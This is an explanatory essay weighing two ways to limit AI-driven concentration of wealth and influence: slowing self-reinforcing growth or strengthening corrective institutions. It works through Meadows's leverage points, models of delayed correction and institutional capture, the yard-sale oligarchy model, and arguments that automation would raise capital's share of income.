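# Slowing Self-Reinforcing Advantage or Strengthening Correction: Which Better Limits AI-Driven Concentration of Influence?

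## What did Meadows claim about the two kinds of feedback loop?

AI-driven concentration of influence is the process by which a few people, firms or AI systems gain a growing share of control over resources, rules and public opinion through artificial intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes from AI to catastrophe, lists surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support as ways the people who control important systems could extend their power, even while the technology works just as they intend. This concentration can also happen without a plan. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said power had gathered in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that humans hand so much economic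 decision-making to AI systems that the systems end up holding much of the power.

Labor leverage is the bargaining power people have because employers and states need their work, taxes or military service. Train drivers have it when nobody else can run the trains. People keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have this influence because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. AI that replaces workers would remove that dependence. According to *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), governments that no longer need their citizens' support will respond far less to their needs. Even a dictator currently needs other people to run the state, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that follows the dictator's commands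 could remove that need.

Concentration of influence need not end in disaster. By the reasoning of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who predicts that it will has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. A society can therefore slow the build-up, for instance with taxes on large incomes and inheritances, or strengthen the institutions that push back, such as unions, elections and oversight bodies. The systems analyst Donella Meadows held that slowing the build-up is usually more powerful. She made the claim in a 1999 essay on "leverage points," her term for places in a complex system where a small shift can produce big changes, and it appears again in slightly different words in her textbook, *Thinking in Systems* (2008).

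### A fortune that earns interest

A $100 million fortune left in the bank is a stock, an amount that has built up over time and can be measured on any given day. Interest is a flow into the stock, measured in dollars per year, while spending, gifts and taxes are flows out. The stock grows whenever inflows exceed outflows. A smaller outflow enlarges it just as a bigger inflow does, so a tax cut has much the same effect as a higher interest rate.

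The bank pays interest as a percentage of what is already in the account, so the inflow grows with the stock. A feedback loop is a closed chain of this sort, running from a stock through some rule or decision to a flow that changes the same stock. This loop amplifies, because more money earns more interest, which adds more money to the account. Meadows's essay uses the older engineering term, "positive feedback loop," in which "positive" does not imply approval. The textbook's term, "reinforcing loop," is clearer.

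The gain of a reinforcing loop is how much it multiplies an advantage each time round. For the fortune, that is the interest rate, less whatever part of the interest the owner spends or pays in tax. Modest differences in gain add up. *Thinking in Systems* follows a bank account for 12 years at several interest rates, with no deposits or withdrawals. If the starting balance is scaled up to $100 million, the account reaches $126.8 million at 2 percent, $201.2 million at 6 percent and $313.8 million at 10 percent. It earns about eight times as much interest at 10 percent as at 2 percent.

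Concentration, though, depends on shares. If every fortune and every wage grew by 5 percent a year, the rich would get richer but their share would stay the same. Their share rises when their wealth grows faster than everything else. A fortune that grows at 5 percent a year in an economy that grows at 2 percent more than doubles its share in 30 years. Shares can also diverge when everyone follows the same growth path, if growth keeps accelerating, as some people expect of an economy run by AI. Whoever is further along the path is then growing faster at any given moment, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a small initial lead would widen proportionally.

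Now suppose a country decides that no fortune should stay above $100 million. Every year, the tax office values the fortune and takes half of whatever exceeds the limit. This tax creates a balancing loop (a negative feedback loop, in the essay), which is a chain of effects that pushes a stock back toward a goal when it drifts away. The tax restrains the fortune but leaves it above the limit. At 5 percent interest, the fortune settles at about $105 million after each year's levy. At 10 percent, it settles at about $111 million, even with the same law and equally diligent enforcement.

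The strength of a balancing loop is how fully, accurately and quickly it corrects a departure from its goal. If the levy had taken nine-tenths of the excess, the fortune would have stayed closer to the limit. Delay is the time between a change in the system and the correction taking effect. If the tax office uses valuations that are three years old, a fortune growing at 2 percent a year will be 6 percent above its recorded value, and one growing at 10 percent will be 33 percent above it. The same three-year delay is therefore a minor problem when a fortune grows slowly, but seriously weakens the levy when it grows quickly.

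### Items 8 and 7

Meadows ranks 12 kinds of intervention, with number 12 the weakest. The strength of balancing loops is number 8 and the gain of reinforcing loops is number 7, so the claim at issue concerns a difference of one place in the ranking.

Under item 8, Meadows says that any balancing loop needs a goal, a monitor that detects departures from it, and a response. In a heating system these are the temperature setting, the thermostat and the furnace. The loop's strength depends on all three parts together, including the accuracy and speed of the monitoring and the speed, power and directness of the response. A tax office has a weak loop if it values fortunes perfectly but has no collectors, or if it has a thousand collectors but relies on the owners to list their own fortunes. Her political example is democracy, in which voters learn what their representatives have done and keep or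 remove them. That loop fails when money limits and biases what voters learn, even if every ballot is counted correctly.

She then qualifies this, stressing that the strength of a balancing loop matters relative to the impact it has to correct. A thermostat that copes on a cold day will fail if somebody opens all the windows. *Thinking in Systems* gives a milder example, in which the thermostat is set at 18°C, it is 10°C outside, and constant heat leakage keeps the room slightly below the setting. By the book's equations, the room levels off at about 17.3°C if a tenth of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures leaks away each hour, and at about 16.2°C with the same furnace in a very leaky house that loses three-tenths. Her other cases are closer to the subject. Traditional controls on fishing were sufficient until radar spotting and drift nets let a few boats wipe out the fish,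 and she thought the power of big industry called for the power of big government to hold it in check.

Item 8 also contains a warning that people who quote the ranking tend to overlook. Some balancing loops are inactive most of the time, like the emergency cooling system of a nuclear power plant. They look expensive, and removing them has no visible effect for years. Meadows considered removing them one of the big mistakes people make, because it narrows the range of conditions the system can survive. She still thought correction was necessary, even though she ranked it lower.

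In item 7, Meadows observes that an unchecked reinforcing loop eventually destroys the system it belongs to. Usually something does check it, either because the loop runs its course or because people reduce its gain, meaning its power to multiply. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, or people take increasingly strong steps to avoid infection. Soil erodes down to bedrock, or people stop overgrazing and plant trees. She concludes that reducing the gain is "usually a more powerful leverage point" than strengthening balancing loops, and much better than letting the reinforcing loop run.

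Her main reason is that balancing loops need time to work. In Forrester's World model, a computer model of how problems such as poverty, resource depletion and unemployment are connected, the rates of population and economic growth are leverage points because slower growth gives the many balancing loops that time. Technology and markets adapt, but with limits and delays. She compares this to driving too fast, when it is more sensible to slow down than to call for more responsive brakes or better steering. The comparison is good, but it assumes that the driver is free to slow down.

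Meadows argues that slowing the change is usually easier than speeding up the response, because most delays can't be shortened. A power plant takes years to build and a child takes years to grow up. "Things take as long as they take," she writes. In the example of the fortune taxed on three-year-old valuations, cutting the tax office's delay to one year would reduce the error at 10 percent growth from 33 percent to 10. Keeping the delay and slowing the fortune's growth to 3 percent would reduce the error to about 9 percent. The two reforms are nearly equally effective. Which is easier depends on the tax office and the legislature, and can't be determined from a loop diagram. Meadows's claim is a practical judgment drawn mostly from factories, populations and forests, and it may or may not apply to institutions that a parliament can redesign in a session.

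A further reason follows from item 8, although she does not spell it out. The correction has to grow with the impact. A levy that is strong enough for this year's fortune will have to be larger next year if the fortune is still outgrowing it, whereas cutting the growth rate reduces the correction needed in every later year. In extreme cases, she drops the "usually". When something changes much faster than its balancing loops can react, as in a very infectious epidemic or a wild speculative bubble, control "must involve slowing down the positive feedbacks." She did not expect the world economy to reach such a state, since in the World model that required the economy to roughly double within a year.

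Meadows's most relevant example for influence is wealth. Systems analysts speak of "success to the successful" when the winners of one round receive the means to win the next. Rich people collect interest and poor people pay it. Rich people can also hire accountants, lean on politicians for lower taxes, and give their children inheritances and good schooling. Meadows writes that anti-poverty programs are weak balancing loops, and that weakening the reinforcing loops would be much more effective. Progressive income tax, inheritance tax and universal high-quality public education are meant to do this. She adds that this works only if the rich have not bought the government that is supposed to maintain these measures.

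The example is weak evidence for the ranking. It compares programs that Meadows describes as weak with taxes and schools whose strength she doesn't specify. Her example of the thermostat and the open windows already shows that a weak correction loses to a strong advantage. To show that slowing beats correcting, she would have to compare equal efforts, such as the same money or political capital spent on each, which she doesn't do. Public education also works differently from the two taxes. It narrows the gap by raising everyone else's prospects while leaving the growth of large fortunes alone.

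In the essay's introduction, Meadows offers the ranking as experience distilled from decades of modeling by many people. She admits that the first version of the list was "not exactly tightly reasoned," calls the revised one a work in progress, and warns that it is dangerous to generalize about complex systems. She gives neither a theorem nor a count of cases for items 8 and 7, though simple mathematics supports her claim under some conditions. Because she says "usually," a single counterexample would not refute the claim, but it is also not enough to decide what to do about a particular fortune or firm.

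### Sorting the tools

Testing the ranking on real policies requires a way to classify them. A workable rule is to call a policy a damping tool if it lowers the rate at which advantage multiplies, and a correction loop if it responds, through institutions, to a measured departure from a goal.

A tax can be either damping or correction. A 40 percent tax on the interest from the $100 million fortune is damping because it cuts growth from 5 percent to 3 percent every year, whether or not anyone thinks the fortune is too large. The levy on everything above $100 million is correction because it has a goal, a monitor and a response, and it takes nothing from a fortune that stays under the limit. The tax office measures something in both cases, but it compares the measurement with a target only for the levy.

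| Tool | Does it change the rate at which advantage multiplies? | Does it respond to a measured departure from a goal? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive income tax | Yes. It lowers the after-tax return on large fortunes every year | No, unless the law ties the rate to a target for inequality | Damping |
| Inheritance tax | Yes, from one generation to the next. It does nothing in between | No | Damping |
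| Company break-ups | Sometimes, if the separate parts lose the advantages of size | Yes. A court or regulator finds too much market power and orders a split | Correction, with possible damping afterward |
| Data portability (users can move their data to a rival service) | Yes. A firm's existing users and data do less to win it new ones | No, unless the duty starts at a certain size of firm | Damping |
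| Unions | Somewhat, when higher wages reduce the profits that owners reinvest | Yes. Members compare pay and conditions with what they consider fair, then bargain or strike | Correction, with some damping |
| Elections | Not directly, though a new government may change the taxes | Yes. Voters compare the government's record with what they want | Correction |
| Oversight bodies | Not directly | Yes. Inspectors compare conduct with a rule and can penalize a breach | Correction |

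Inheritance tax is the least clear example of a damping tool, because it takes a share of the stock once a generation and leaves the yearly return unchanged. Over a long enough period, it still lowers the effective growth rate. A fortune that grows at 5 percent for 30 years multiplies 4.3 times. If the heirs then pay 40 percent, it has multiplied 2.6 times, the same as if it had grown at about 3.2 percent a year. *Thinking in Systems* describes the tax as a way of starting the game over with each new generation, which overstates the effect of a 40 percent rate. The tax also does nothing to slow the growth of the fortune, or of whatever influence it buys, during the first 29 years.

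Break-ups are harder to classify, and the table follows Meadows in counting them as correction. She discusses antitrust law under item 8 of her essay, with other measures that keep companies from distorting prices and so protect the market's ability to correct itself. The textbook describes antitrust laws as feedback loops that keep any one competitor from taking over entirely, and credits them with the many American carmakers shrinking to three rather than one. A limit on market share does have a goal, a monitor and a response. But antitrust law can also be read as damping. A ban on buying up rivals stops a firm from turning this year's profits into next year's market share, and it can do so long before anyone has found the firm to be dominant. The choice affects how the evidence is scored, because a break-up that restored competition would count in favor of correction under Meadows's classification,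 but in favor of damping if it worked because the successor firms could no longer compound their lead.

The textbook is also less strict about the division than the essay. It lists higher tax rates for the rich, inheritance tax, public welfare, labor unions, and equal health care and education together as ways to break the loop of the rich getting richer, and doesn't rank them. The two kinds can also overlap. When people respond to an epidemic by avoiding infection, they react to a measured danger, as a balancing loop does, and reduce the rate at which the disease multiplies. An income tax whose top rate rose automatically whenever the richest 1%'s share of wealth passed a set figure would work in the same way.

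Meadows puts taxes in three places on her list. In item 12, at the very bottom, she groups them with subsidies and standards as numbers that absorb perhaps 99 percent of political attention and rarely change how a system behaves. Yet pollution taxes are among her examples of stronger balancing loops in item 8, and progressive income tax is one of her main examples in item 7. She reconciles these placements with the caveat that a number becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list, as interest rates and birth rates do because they control the gain of a reinforcing loop. On that reading, an income tax belongs in item 7 only so far as it slows the growth of large fortunes. A steep rate that rich people can avoid stays in item 12. So, presumably, does a small change to a rate they do pay, since raising the tax on the fortune's interest from 40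 to 42 percent lowers its growth only from 3.0 to 2.9 percent a year. Meadows doesn't say how large a cut in growth would move a tax from item 12 to item 7.

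## When does slowing growth beat stronger correction?

Meadows based her ranking on experience, but a few small equations can show when it would hold. Let x be the amount by which one group's influence exceeds a target, such as an agreed limit on the richest families' share of national wealth. The excess grows at a rate g, the gain of the reinforcing loop, and institutions remove it at a rate b, both in percent per year. A damping tool lowers g, while stronger correction raises b. Which works better depends on how quickly the institutions act and whether the excess weakens them.

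### Correction that acts at once

If institutions see the excess and respond immediately, the equation is

dx/dt = (g − b)·x

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The excess shrinks if b is larger than g and grows if b is smaller. With g at 5 percent and b at 3 percent, it grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. Cutting g to 2 percent would make it shrink by 1 percent a year, and so would raising b to 6 percent. A point off g always equals a point on b, so the ranking has no basis here. A government should simply do whichever is cheaper.

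The levy on the $100 million fortune worked slightly differently, because the whole fortune earned interest but the levy applied only to the part above the limit. Suppose such a fortune grows at 5 percent a year and a weaker levy removes 10 percent of the excess each year. The fortune settles at $200 million. Cutting growth to 4 percent lowers that to $167 million, while raising the levy to 11 percent lowers it only to $183 million, so a one-point cut in growth does more than a one-point rise in the levy. But halving the growth rate has the same effect as doubling the levy, since each leaves the fortune at $133 million. The answer therefore depends partly on whether "equal efforts" means equal percentage points or equal proportions.

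### Correction that arrives late

Institutions rarely act at once. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI that controls physical machines, divides the lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts. Roughly, it takes time to notice a change, time to respond, and time for the response to reach the people affected. Let T be the total delay in years. The correction then depends on the excess as it stood T years ago:

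dx/dt = g·x(t) − b·x(t − T)

If g times T is 1 or more, no value of b can bring the excess down permanently. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) proved this for exactly this equation in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, and remarked that it had not been stated explicitly in the literature. The main steps of the proof need only some trigonometry.

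The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so b must exceed g. If it doesn't, the correction fails even without a delay. A delay weakens it further, because the correction then responds to the excess from T years ago, which was smaller than the excess now if the excess is growing.

There is also a ceiling, because a strong correction based on old information overshoots. Exactly at the ceiling, x swings above and below zero forever, with swings that neither fade nor grow. Such a swing has the form x = cos(ωt), where ω is its speed. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions:

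g = b·cos(ωT) and ω = b·sin(ωT)

Write θ for ωT, the angle through which the swing turns during the delay. Dividing the second condition by the first and rearranging gives

gT = θ / tan θ

Between zero and a quarter turn, tan θ is larger than θ, so the right-hand side is less than 1. Steady swings of this kind can therefore exist only if gT is less than 1. As gT rises toward 1, θ shrinks toward zero and the ceiling, g divided by cos θ, falls toward the floor. The two meet at gT = 1, leaving no usable b, and Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that there is none for larger gT either.

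For a delay of 10 years and growth of 5 percent, gT is 0.5. Solving for θ gives about 1.17 radians, whose cosine is about 0.394, so the ceiling is 5 percent divided by 0.394, or about 12.7 percent. The same method gives the other limits below. The last column shows the fastest lasting decline any choice of b can achieve, which equals 1/T − g.

| Growth g | Delay T | b must be above | b must be below | Fastest decline in the excess |
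|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 0% | 15.7% | 10% a year |
| 2.5% | 10 years | 2.5% | 14.2% | 7.5% a year |
| 5% | 10 years | 5% | 12.7% | 5% a year |
| 10% | 10 years | No value works | No value works | None |
| 5% | 5 years | 5% | 28.3% | 15% a year |
| 10% | 5 years | 10% | 25.4% | 10% a year |

This is the best mathematical support for Meadows's claim. When an advantage grows at 10 percent a year and correction takes 10 years, a government cannot bring the excess under control, however much it raises penalties. Slowing the growth to 5 percent makes control possible. Correction fails once its delay exceeds about 1.44 times the advantage's doubling time. If an advantage doubled every year, correction would have to arrive within about 17 months.

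Even when gT is less than 1, strengthening correction soon starts to slow recovery. With growth of 5 percent and a delay of 10 years, recovery is fastest when b is about 6.1 percent, barely above the floor.

To see why swings can grow, suppose that the excess has stood at 1 for a decade when institutions begin to remove it, with b at 20 percent. Their records are 10 years old, so they remove 0.2 every year. The excess is gone in just under six years, but the records still show an excess of 1, so the institutions continue for another four years and leave the group 0.95 below the target. The decline then begins to appear in the records, but too late to stop the shortfall from growing to about 2.1 in year 18, more than twice the original excess. The institutions eventually push harder in the other direction, again because their records are out of date. With b at 8 percent, the excess would have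 been 0.61 after 10 years and 0.14 after 20, and the small swings that followed would have died away.

Delayed correction can destabilize aircraft. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) cites the investigation of the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which blamed accumulated faults together with overcompensation and delayed reactions by the control systems. The paper also describes how filters that clean up noisy sensor readings in drones add to the delay, which can make the drone less stable. A regulator that spends an extra two years perfecting its evidence makes much the same trade-off between accuracy and speed.

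The equation's swings grow without limit, but a real share of influence must stay between 0 and 100 percent. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied an institution that punishes deviant behavior after a delay. In that model, the deviant share of the population always stays between zero and one. Near its resting point, the model behaves like the equation above with g set to zero. It is stable as long as the strength of the correction times the delay stays below π/2, about 1.57, which matches the 15.7 percent in the table's first row. Beyond that limit, the swings start small and level off at a finite size. An institution that switches more abruptly from tolerance to punishment reaches the limit at a shorter delay.

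Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, and the results depended heavily on how the agents made decisions. Agents that reacted immediately to the current level of alarm were stable without a delay, but once the delay reached eight steps, 96 percent of their runs ended in large swings. These agents misbehaved whenever the alarm was low, and the punishment came too late. Agents with fixed habits never produced large swings at any delay tested. Agents that learned from past punishments fell in between, with large swings in 66 percent of runs at a delay of 20 steps. The simulation did not model firms, but firms with good lawyers probably resemble the reactive agents more than the habitual ones.

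This partly supports Meadows, because lowering g can succeed where raising b cannot. But a balancing loop's strength includes its speed, and shortening the delay T lowers gT just as effectively as slowing growth. At 10 percent growth and a 10-year delay, halving either one makes control possible again. Halving the delay leaves a wider range of workable values for b and allows the excess to fall by up to 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent after halving growth. The case for slowing growth first therefore depends on how far institutions can shorten their delays, and antitrust cases often run for years.

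Institutions can also overcome this limit by acting on forecasts. Claussen's *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* (2002) finds the same limit for systems that change in steps. If an authority reviews the excess once a year using figures that are 10 years old, simple correction fails once growth reaches 10 percent a year. But Claussen also notes that a controller can exceed the limit if it accounts for the corrections it has already applied. Kunisch and Rodrigues's own method estimates the present state, predicts what it will be when the correction arrives, and responds to that prediction. A competition authority does something similar when it blocks a merger because it expects the merger to create market power.

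Fast growth magnifies forecasting errors. Over 10 years, an error in the starting estimate grows to 1.65 times its original size if the excess grows at 5 percent a year, and to 2.7 times if it grows at 10 percent. An authority that expects 5 percent growth but gets 10 percent will underestimate the excess after 10 years by about 40 percent. Slower growth makes prediction easier, so damping is still useful even when forecasting offers a way around the limit.

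### Correction that weakens as the excess grows

Capture is the use of concentrated wealth or power to weaken or redirect the institutions meant to limit it. A simple way to represent it is to let the strength of correction fall as x rises:

b = B / (1 + kx)

Here B is the strength of the institutions before anyone has weakened them, and k is how sensitive they are to the group's influence. If k is 1, an excess of 1 cuts their strength in half. This version does not include delay.

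Suppose g is 5 percent, B is 10 percent and k is 1. At an excess of 0.5, correction is 6.7 percent a year, so the excess shrinks by about 1.7 percent a year. At an excess of 2, correction is only 3.3 percent, so the excess grows by about 1.7 percent a year, which weakens correction further. The boundary is x = 1, where correction and growth are both 5 percent. An excess that starts below 1 shrinks toward zero, while one that starts above 1 keeps growing. Two countries with identical laws could therefore end up very differently because one started at 0.9 and the other at 1.1.

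The boundary is at (B/g − 1)/k. Halving g from 5 to 2.5 percent moves it from 1 to 3, and so does doubling B from 10 to 20 percent. As with the levy, dividing g by a given factor has the same effect as multiplying B by that factor. But cutting g by one percentage point moves the boundary further than raising B by one point. Cutting g from 5 to 4 percent moves it to 1.5, while raising B from 10 to 11 percent moves it to 1.2.

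That difference widens as capture advances. A one-point cut in g always lowers the growth rate of the excess by a full point. A one-point increase in B lowers it by only 1/(1 + kx) of a point, because the group's influence weakens new powers along with old ones. At an excess of 9, institutions work at a tenth of their original strength. Reversing the growth would then require cutting g from 5 percent to below 1 percent, or raising B from 10 percent to above 50 percent. The proportional change is the same, but the cut is 4 points and the increase is 40. If the difficulty of a reform depends on the number of points, Meadows's ranking is right here, and the advantage of slowing growth increases the longer a society waits.

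A third option is to protect the institutions themselves. Secure budgets and limits on political donations lower k, and halving k moves the boundary from 1 to 2. Meadows doesn't include this option when she compares damping with a stronger response to the excess.

### A model of wealth exchange

The equations so far assume that an advantage grows. Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, and his co-authors derived a similar equation from individual transactions. They started with the Yard-Sale Model, in which people meet in pairs and bet a fraction of the poorer person's wealth on a coin toss. If someone with $1,000 meets someone with $100 and the fraction is a tenth, each risks $10, which is 1 percent of the richer person's wealth and 10 percent of the poorer person's.

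Boghosian and two colleagues proved in 2015 that one person eventually ends up with everything, even with a fair coin. The rich can survive longer losing streaks because they stake a smaller part of what they own. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues added two opposing forces. Redistribution takes a fraction τ of everyone's wealth per unit of time and shares the proceeds equally, so people above the average pay and people below it receive. This creates a balancing loop that pulls wealth toward the average. Wealth-attained advantage represents whatever makes money easier to earn for people who already have it. It biases the coin toward the richer person by an amount that depends on the wealth gap between the two people and on a number ζ.

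An oligarchy appears when advantage (ζ) is greater than redistribution (τ). Oligarchy here means that a vanishingly small part of the population holds a substantial share of all wealth. That share settles at 1 − τ/ζ. If advantage is 5 and redistribution is 3, in the same units, the oligarchy ends up with 40 percent of all wealth. If redistribution rises to 5 or more, there is no oligarchy. Simulations with 64 to 512 people came closer to this formula as the number of people increased.

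The following year, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, worked out how the oligarch's share, c, changes over time:

dc/dt = c·[ζ(1 − c) − τ]

While c is small, it grows at a rate of about ζ − τ, just as an excess grows at g − b when correction is immediate. The initial pace depends on the difference between advantage and redistribution, while the final value of c depends on their ratio. Doubling both ζ and τ would leave the oligarch with the same 40 percent, reached about twice as fast.

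Here, a one-point increase in redistribution lowers the final share slightly more than a one-point cut in advantage. Cutting advantage from 5 to 4 reduces the share from 40 to 25 percent, while raising redistribution from 3 to 4 reduces it to 20 percent. The taxed fortune gave the opposite result, so these small differences probably reflect how each equation represents growth and correction more than how real societies work.

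More importantly, damping alone fails. Even if ζ is zero, so that the rich have no special advantage, wealth still ends up with one person unless there is some redistribution. Boghosian and Börgers (2023), in *ODE models of wealth concentration and taxation*, reach a similar conclusion about income tax using a simplified version of the equation. In their model, taxing a fixed fraction of the oligarchs' gains slows their rise, but they still own everything in the long run. The same is true of the progressive income tax that Meadows favored, as long as it never takes all of the gains.

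An income tax becomes more useful once something else is redistributing wealth. Suppose advantage is 5 and a wealth tax removes 3, leaving an oligarch with 40 percent. Adding a 50 percent income tax on gains cuts the effective advantage to 2.5, below the 3 that the wealth tax removes, and the oligarch disappears. Neither tax could do this alone at these rates.

Who pays also matters, because redistribution at very large levels of wealth determines whether an oligarchy forms, according to *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020). A tax that falls heavily on doctors and shop owners but misses billionaires would not move the threshold. Boghosian and Börgers show that a progressive wealth tax that starts at the same rate as a flat one does not move the threshold either, but it leaves any oligarchs with a smaller share of wealth.

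They also suggest a version with capture, in which oligarchs use their power to reduce the wealth tax as their share rises. In the simplest case, the tax rate is proportional to the share of wealth everyone else still holds. The threshold stays the same, but falling short of it has much larger consequences. With advantage at 5 and an initial tax rate of 4, the oligarchs would end up with all the wealth, compared with 20 percent if the tax rate stayed constant.

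In another version, the advantage itself rises with wealth, so oligarchs who double their share quadruple the rate at which they take what others own. This creates a tipping point even though the tax never weakens. If the tax rate is 16 percent of the advantage parameter, oligarchs with less than 20 percent of all wealth see their share shrink toward zero, while those with more than 20 percent move toward 80 percent. Once the tax exceeds a quarter of the advantage parameter, both the tipping point and the oligarchy disappear. This version might fit an AI company whose profits, data and political access together improve its position better than it fits a bank account, but nobody has measured the numbers needed to tell.

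### Cost, feasibility and control

None of these equations includes the cost of either policy. If lowering g by a point costs twice as much as raising b by a point, correction is the better choice when it acts at once. Under heavy capture, where lowering g by a point does as much as raising B by 10, damping would still be better at that cost. The cost of damping might include lost investment, which could make other people poorer. The wealth-exchange model can't represent this because people in it only pass existing wealth to one another. Boghosian and colleagues write that the model needs production, consumption and more sophisticated redistribution before anyone uses it to study policy.

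The equations assume that g and b can be set to any value and will stay there. In practice, a legislature can double a tax rate in an afternoon, but it can't double the number of experienced tax inspectors that quickly. Its successors may cut the rate just as fast, whereas an established inspectorate is harder to dismantle.

They also don't specify who chooses between damping and correction. The capture equation favors damping because it lets influence weaken only correction. Boghosian and colleagues observe that real oligarchs worry less about individual transactions than about taxes, and lobby against progressive, capital gains and inheritance taxes. Suppose that g is 5 percent only because a 40 percent tax reduces an underlying growth rate of 8.3 percent. If the group gets the tax repealed, the boundary in the capture model falls from 1 to 0.2. An excess of 0.5, which was shrinking under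 the tax, then enters runaway growth.

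## How would AI strengthen the loops that concentrate wealth and influence?

How fast a large fortune grows depends mostly on the return on capital, which here means everything productive other than labor, such as machines, buildings and software. That return has tended to fall when capital grew faster than the number of people available to use it. AI could remove this restraint and also give owners of capital more money to spend on shaping policy.

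### Labor scarcity as a balancing loop

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to explain why accumulation has tended to correct itself. Two carpenters who already have a hammer each gain little from a third. Similarly, when rich people save more, capital per worker rises and each extra machine adds less to output than the last, so the return on capital falls. Workers with more equipment also produce more per hour, so wages rise. The extra saving therefore slows the growth of other people's fortunes and raises the pay of people who own no capital.

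Labor scarcity is thus a balancing loop. Employers who are short of workers bid up wages even if no law requires it and no one is trying to reduce inequality. The loop limits how much income capital earns, but not how concentrated its ownership is. Trammell and Patel note that two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which hardly affects income inequality because so little income comes from carrots. Concentrated ownership of capital matters more because capital has earned between 20 and 40 percent of national income in rich countries.

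The strength of the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages rising 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists write it as σ, and in the standard equation with a constant σ and unchanged technology,

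capital income / labor income = c·(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. If σ is below 1, more capital per worker lowers capital's share of income. If it is above 1, more capital raises the share. Suppose that capital starts with 40 percent:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after capital per worker doubles | Capital share after it rises a hundredfold |
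|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 43% | 63% |
| 2 | 49% | 87% |

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that σ has long been above 1, so that inequality tends to grow until war or an heir's overspending interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which makes sense if labor is scarce. Growth in these countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, but it should have sped up as technology improved if machines could multiply without workers.

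Piketty's main evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century. They had less capital relative to output, which would have raised capital's share of income if the elasticity were low, but that share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite a study that excludes housing and adjusts for depreciation, in which the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

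### What happens if the correction ends

In Trammell and Patel's account, AI and robots eventually become good enough that the supply of workers no longer limits production. Additional robots then remain useful even when there are already many, and the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100 percent. Wages no longer offset unequal ownership, so the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of wealth.

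That distribution is much more unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, they estimate well over 0.9, because the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the shares and the poorest half own 1 percent. Shares matter more than total wealth here because they are claims on the firms that would use AI. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which give them no claim on those firms.

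With full automation, inequality would settle at a high level if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of perhaps 0.95, while the highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But rich people tend to save a larger share and earn higher returns, and with full automation those differences would compound.

Suppose a group holds 20 percent of all wealth, and its wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. With continuous growth, the ratio of the group's wealth to the rest grows by a factor of e^(gap × years). The ratio starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and reaches about 0.68 after 50 years, which gives the group about 40 percent of all wealth. After 100 years the group holds about 65 percent. With a gap of 10 points, it reaches about 40 percent in 10 years and 65 percent in 20. At that rate,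 a correction that took 10 years would arrive after the group's share had doubled.

AI could widen the wealth gap by raising returns on capital, even if rich people saved no more of their income than they do now. Suppose everyone lives on income from capital, with the rich saving 80 percent of it and everyone else saving 40 percent. At a 5 percent return, their wealth grows by 4 and 2 percent a year, a difference of 2 points. At a 25 percent return, the same saving rates produce growth of 20 and 10 percent, a difference of 10 points. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent. People without fortunes can currently narrow the gap by saving part of their wages, but they would lose most of that ability in such an economy.

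Returns also differ between investors. From 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Large investors can buy into young private firms that small savers cannot, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. AI might reduce this advantage by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the advantage would disappear.

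Some of the forces that now break up old fortunes would also weaken. New founders regularly overtake established investors, but an AI system that starts companies would belong to someone who already has capital. Heirs can still squander their inheritance, though trusts increasingly prevent this. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones partly by importing equipment for workers who produced little without it. If equipment no longer needs workers, a country's relative income will depend largely on how much capital it had at the start. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could prevent extreme inequality.

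### How far could capital's share rise?

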